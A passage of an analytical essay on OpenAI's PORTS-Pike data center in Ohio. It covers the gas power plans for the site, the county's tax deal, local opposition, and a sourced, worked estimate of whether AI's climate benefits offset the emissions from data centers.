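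SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first 800 MW should open in 2028, largely using power lines and equipment that the utility AEP already has. After that, the campus will need new power plants. The full plan is for SB Energy to operate 9.2 GW of gas generation costing $33 billion, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* (2026). In November 2026 Ohio regulators were considering a 1.7 GW plant, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). It is unclear who will own the gas plants, since OpenAI's announcement names SB Energy only as the owner of the data center.

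Ownership affects who loses money if OpenAI needs less power than it expects. OpenAI said SB Energy would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and new transmission lines, and that none of it would be passed on to ratepayers in Ohio or the surrounding region. This promise is more specific than the January pledge, but it does not cover the capacity market, where the first 800 MW could add to demand before any of the new gas plants are running.

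### What Pike County would receive

Pike County's commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy on November 18, 2026. Under the proposed terms, each data center building would be fully exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay the county, its schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion (Pike County, 2026).

That figure assumes 17 buildings. SB Energy would owe $120 million in early payments whatever happens, then about $5.4 million a year for each building. If it built only five, the total over 15 years would be about $526 million. A further $300 million depends on a new port authority exempting construction materials from sales tax, and the conditions for another $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion were still under discussion. The project would also bring an estimated 2,500 permanent jobs with an average salary of about $110,000.

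These are large sums for a rural county, but much of the money replaces taxes the company would otherwise owe, so the gross figures overstate the county's gain. The same caution applies to the $160 million in benefits that OpenAI advertised for Pike County and Ohio residents. Just over half of it, $84 million, is credit for OpenAI's own coding tool, at $100 each for students across the state. The rest is $40 million from OpenAI and $40 million from SB Energy.

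The county's handling of the deal also drew complaints. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that lawyers finished the term sheet at 1:30 a.m. on the day of the vote, and that the presiding commissioner said the board was seeing the whole document for the first time. Commissioners called the deal the largest community benefit package in the country. The county's lawyer told the meeting that no money would come until the parties signed a definitive agreement. Six days later, residents spent more than three hours talking about their land, health and homes, according to *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026). Health is a particular concern because Pike County already has the ninth-highest cancer rate among Ohio's counties, and Oil & Gas Watch reported that the first gas plant could emit nearly 2,400 tons of pollutants a year, including those that form smog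 and soot. The two sides were still negotiating on November 29, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

### How to tell whether OpenAI keeps the pledge

The most useful evidence would be the power contracts, including the minimum payments, the length of the commitment and the fee for leaving early. If a data center signs for 15 years but needs a plant with a 30-year life, someone else bears the risk for the remaining 15 years. Where companies keep these terms confidential, the next best evidence is a utility commission's ruling, particularly if consumer advocates could see the contract and question the utility about it.

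A separate rate for large customers helps by keeping their costs in their own account, but Wisconsin's experience suggests checking which costs the rate leaves out. Wisconsin's rate covered the plants, but it needed a collateral rule to cover bankruptcy and could not fully cover the line. Testing flexible load would require hourly records of how much each site cut its use when the grid was short of power.

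OpenAI has promised an annual report on PORTS-Pike covering local hiring, community investment, water use and energy use. The report would answer most questions about water, but fewer about electricity bills unless it also included contract terms and the project's payments for grid equipment. OpenAI also plans an Ohio Community Compact with "specific, public measures", but in August it was still meeting residents and officials to work out what those would be.

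### Local opposition and its results

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town voted in favor of data centers. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026) also cites pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Places that put data centers on the ballot probably had more opposition to begin with, so the results do not measure national opinion. Still, they are a bad sign for companies that need local zoning approval.

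In Texas, which has three Stargate sites, Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions, and then won the election for governor. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which could cost a projected $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

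Opponents at the Stargate sites have had mixed results. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers, Epoch AI reported, but the Stargate site there is mainly a server factory and would have a data center of at most 0.3 GW. In Port Washington, a judge dismissed a challenge to the campus's public subsidies in September, and the opponents said they would keep fighting (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*).

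The most serious obstacle so far has come in New Mexico, where OpenAI's partners plan to run a 2.2 GW campus on gas without relying on the local grid. The on-site plant would still need gas piped across land that belongs to others, and in March 2026 the State Land Office blocked a pipeline to the site. Environmental groups then asked FERC to allow more time for public comment, which Cleanview thought could delay the project by years.

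## Do AI's benefits justify its emissions?

Dilg's remarks at the alumni panel suggested a climate argument for AI, but the argument needs two steps that she did not state.

| Step | Did Dilg say it? |
|---|---|
| Present methods will not solve climate change in time | Implied by her call for a "step change" |
| AI could transform scientific discovery and engineering | Yes |
| The discoveries will cut emissions soon enough to matter | No, supplied here |
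| The cuts will exceed the emissions from running AI | No, supplied here |
| People can manage AI's other risks while developing it | Partly; she wanted work on the risks "with equal intensity" |
| Society should push AI forward | Yes |

There is good evidence that the world is not cutting emissions fast enough. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the International Energy Agency's latest annual outlook, reports that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025 but the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. It is less clear that a lack of discoveries is the main reason. Governments at the UN climate talks in November 2026 failed to adopt even a goal for electrification, and better science would not have settled that disagreement.

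The two missing steps are harder to defend, and they depend on how much data centers emit and how much AI can save.

### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of global demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. These totals cover all computing, including email and video. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers is growing much faster and rose 50% in 2025.

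The IEA bases its forecast on the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship and the power each will draw. In its central case, yearly shipments of AI chips are 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025, according to the agency's *Key questions on energy and AI*. In a higher case, demand is stronger and shortages of chips and grid equipment ease. In a lower one, AI companies struggle to make money and investment falls. The IEA barely changed its central forecast in 2026 despite the investment boom, because it expected shortages of memory chips, turbines and grid connections to hold back construction.

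Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for the United States in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They estimated that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and would use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. Their full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh.

The 2030 total depends most on how hard the servers answering users' requests will work. The central case assumes they run at 20% of their computing capacity on average and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% increases the total to 782 TWh, while cutting AI chip shipments by 15% lowers it to 578 TWh. The central case also assumes that every custom AI chip in the forecast goes to a data center in the United States, which is probably an overestimate. None of the cases allows for a shortage of grid power that would leave chips waiting for a connection.

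In 2025, the IEA forecast that US data centers would use only about 430 TWh in 2030. The difference between the two forecasts is larger than all the electricity US data centers used in 2024.

### What data centers emit

The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) estimates that electricity for the world's data centers, excluding their backup generators, caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. In 2026, the agency projected about 350 million tonnes for 2035, roughly 2% of emissions from the world's power plants. This is a small share, but data centers are one of the few sectors whose emissions the IEA expects to rise through 2030.

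Estimates for the United States are less settled. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimated that 403 of the largest sites were responsible for 37 to 54 million tonnes of emissions in the year to April 2025. They assumed that each site drew on every power plant in its grid region in proportion to the plant's output. On that assumption, generating the sites' electricity emitted 0.545 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 48% more than the US average.

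That last figure looks too high. Guidi and colleagues attribute 15% of the electricity to coal and 38% to gas. Coal plants emit roughly 1 tonne per megawatt-hour and gas plants about 0.4, so this mix should produce about 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At the study's central estimate of 82 TWh, total emissions would be about 25 million tonnes, compared with the 45 million reported in the study.

An average of this kind is also a poor guide to the effect of a new data center, because the plants that respond to extra demand are often the dirtier ones. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) modeled high and moderate data center growth. In the high-growth case, developers could not add many new plants by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants ran more often and met 55% to 85% of the extra demand.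 By 2035, US power sector emissions were 6% to 13% higher than with moderate growth, but still below their 2024 level because cleaner plants kept replacing old ones.

Some of this may already be happening. Utilities in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, almost doubled their coal generation in 2025, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Nationally, coal generation rose 13% and power-sector emissions rose 3.8%, but Energy Connects' *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025* attributes the coal increase to higher gas prices as well as data centers.

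### A worked example: the gas plant at PORTS-Pike

The gas plant planned for OpenAI's Ohio campus shows what one very large project could add. Its yearly emissions depend on its capacity, its capacity factor and the carbon dioxide it emits per megawatt-hour. Assume that all 9.2 GW run at a capacity factor of 85% and emit 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a rate typical of efficient gas plants:

9,200 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.85 × 0.37 tonnes ≈ 25 million tonnes a year

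The US power industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, according to *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026). This one plant would add about 1.7%, roughly what 5 million American cars emit. The total leaves out methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

Both assumptions could be wrong. The rate of 0.37 tonnes suits a combined-cycle plant, which uses its waste heat to generate more electricity. SB Energy plans to use three types of turbine, including a small one similar to a jet engine, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant*. Day and Chediak's figures imply about 0.48 tonnes for plants that do not reuse their heat. At that rate the total would be 33 million tonnes.

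The capacity factor could well be lower than 85%. The IEA found that a data center relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. Such a plant would run at 59% to 77% of its capacity even if the data center always drew full power. At 60%, the Ohio plant would emit about 18 million tonnes. But according to the Department of Energy, SB Energy has promised to make spare power available to the grid, and those sales would raise emissions.

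Most of this plant is still only planned. About 2 GW is now in permitting, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. That part would emit about 5.5 million tonnes a year on the original assumptions.

### How much AI could save

The IEA's 2025 analysis found that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. AI can save around 10% of a building's energy by adjusting its heating and cooling, and 5% to 10% of the energy used in transport by improving routes and driving. It can also help operators find methane leaks, run power plants more efficiently and carry more power on existing lines.

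The potential saving is four times the emissions the agency expects from all data centers that year. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reported the agency's conclusion that the cuts could be "far larger" than data center emissions but "far smaller" than those needed to address climate change.

These figures measure only potential savings. The IEA said there was "no momentum" to ensure wide adoption and that the total effect could be marginal. Many energy companies lack staff with digital skills, and much of the equipment that AI would control is not connected to a network. A year later, AI's energy use was still growing faster than companies were adopting these tools, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

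Economic growth could also cancel the savings. In 2026 the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. It also estimated that if AI speeds up economic growth, energy demand could be 1% to 4% higher in 2035. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, but they are close enough that the net saving could be zero.

The estimate of 1,400 million tonnes is also a poor test of Dilg's argument. It leaves out the breakthrough discoveries she was hoping for. A much cheaper battery or a better way to make cement could save far more than smarter thermostats, and AI can help by narrowing thousands of candidate materials to the few worth testing. But the estimate also includes many savings that do not need campuses like Stargate's, since a program that controls a building's heating can run on a small computer. A climate justification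 for a gigawatt data center would have to count only the savings that would not happen, or would happen later, without it.

Dilg's case included health and science as well as climate. One way to weigh those benefits against emissions is to put a price on the damage. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of harm, the Ohio plant would cause about $5 billion of harm a year. A campus that sped up medical research could plausibly be worth more than that. But the people harmed by a warmer climate would often not share in the gains, and OpenAI would not have to pay them.

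### Early emissions and late savings

I think the most serious problem with the argument is that the plants will emit as soon as they run, while any emissions cuts from discoveries are uncertain and will come later.

This matters because warming depends mostly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. If the full Ohio plant runs for ten years before any discovery made there takes effect, it will have emitted about 250 million tonnes. If a discovery then cuts emissions elsewhere by 50 million tonnes a year while the plant keeps running, the net reduction is 25 million a year, and offsetting the first decade's emissions takes another ten years. A large enough breakthrough would offset them quickly, but if it never comes, they still add to warming.

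Gas plants also last for decades. Over OpenAI's 20-year lease, the full Ohio plant would emit about 500 million tonnes. If OpenAI needed less power than expected, the plant might stay open. Once the owner has paid for it, they have reason to run it whenever the price of electricity covers fuel and upkeep. Running it could cut emissions if it displaced coal, or raise them if it displaced wind, solar or nuclear power.

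Demand forecasts may also be too high. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centers, had requested grid connections for more than 230 GW, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Day and Chediak counted 99 gas plants planned at US data centers, with 126 GW of capacity, which could emit 318 million tonnes a year, but noted that developers probably won't build them all. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. At the same emissions per gigawatt, that would emit about 38 to 68 million tonnes a year.

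Lower demand would weaken both the case against AI's emissions and the case for approving so many gas plants now. Smith and colleagues found that data centers' energy use in 2024 was at the low end of their laboratory's earlier estimate, and that newer forecasts of AI chip shipments for 2030 were up to 50% lower. But forecasts of demand may not keep falling, because the newer chips are more powerful and expected spending on them has risen. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but tasks such as making video or running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer.

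### Paying for clean power

The best reply to these objections is that data centers do not have to run on gas. A technology company can sign a long-term contract for the output of a new clean power plant, which makes the plant easier to finance. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Carter and colleagues thought such purchases could offset some of the extra emissions in their model.

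How much a contract helps depends on its terms. If the developer would have built the solar farm anyway, the contract changes little. A company that buys enough solar power to match its use over a year still needs power from other plants at night, unless it also pays for storage.

AI companies can afford cleaner power. An advanced data center, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, which the IEA puts at five to ten times the cost of a nuclear plant. Building a reactor to supply one would therefore add very roughly 10% to 20% to the data center's capital cost. Time is the harder problem, since few new reactors can open before the 2030s.

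Data centers could still help finance those reactors, along with the geothermal plants Dilg wanted. The first plants of a new type are expensive, and utilities hesitate to make their customers pay for them. An AI company that needs firm power may be willing to pay more, and if builders learn from the early plants, later ones should cost everyone less. This is a stronger climate argument for data centers than the one about discovery, because it holds even if AI never discovers anything useful for the climate. The IEA found that conditional agreements between data center operators and small-reactor projects grew from 25 GW to 45 GW, but these agreements don't guarantee that the reactors will be built.

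Companies with the money to buy clean power are also backing gas. Two gas plants planned for Amazon and Microsoft data centers in West Texas could together emit as much as 45 million tonnes a year, Day and Chediak reported. Both companies say their climate goals have not changed, and Amazon is looking at solar power and batteries for its site.

AI's possible benefits are a reason to build data centers, but they do not by themselves justify running them on gas for 20 years. That would be justified only if waiting for cleaner power would delay the benefits enough to do more harm than the extra emissions. Dilg did not try to show this at the panel.
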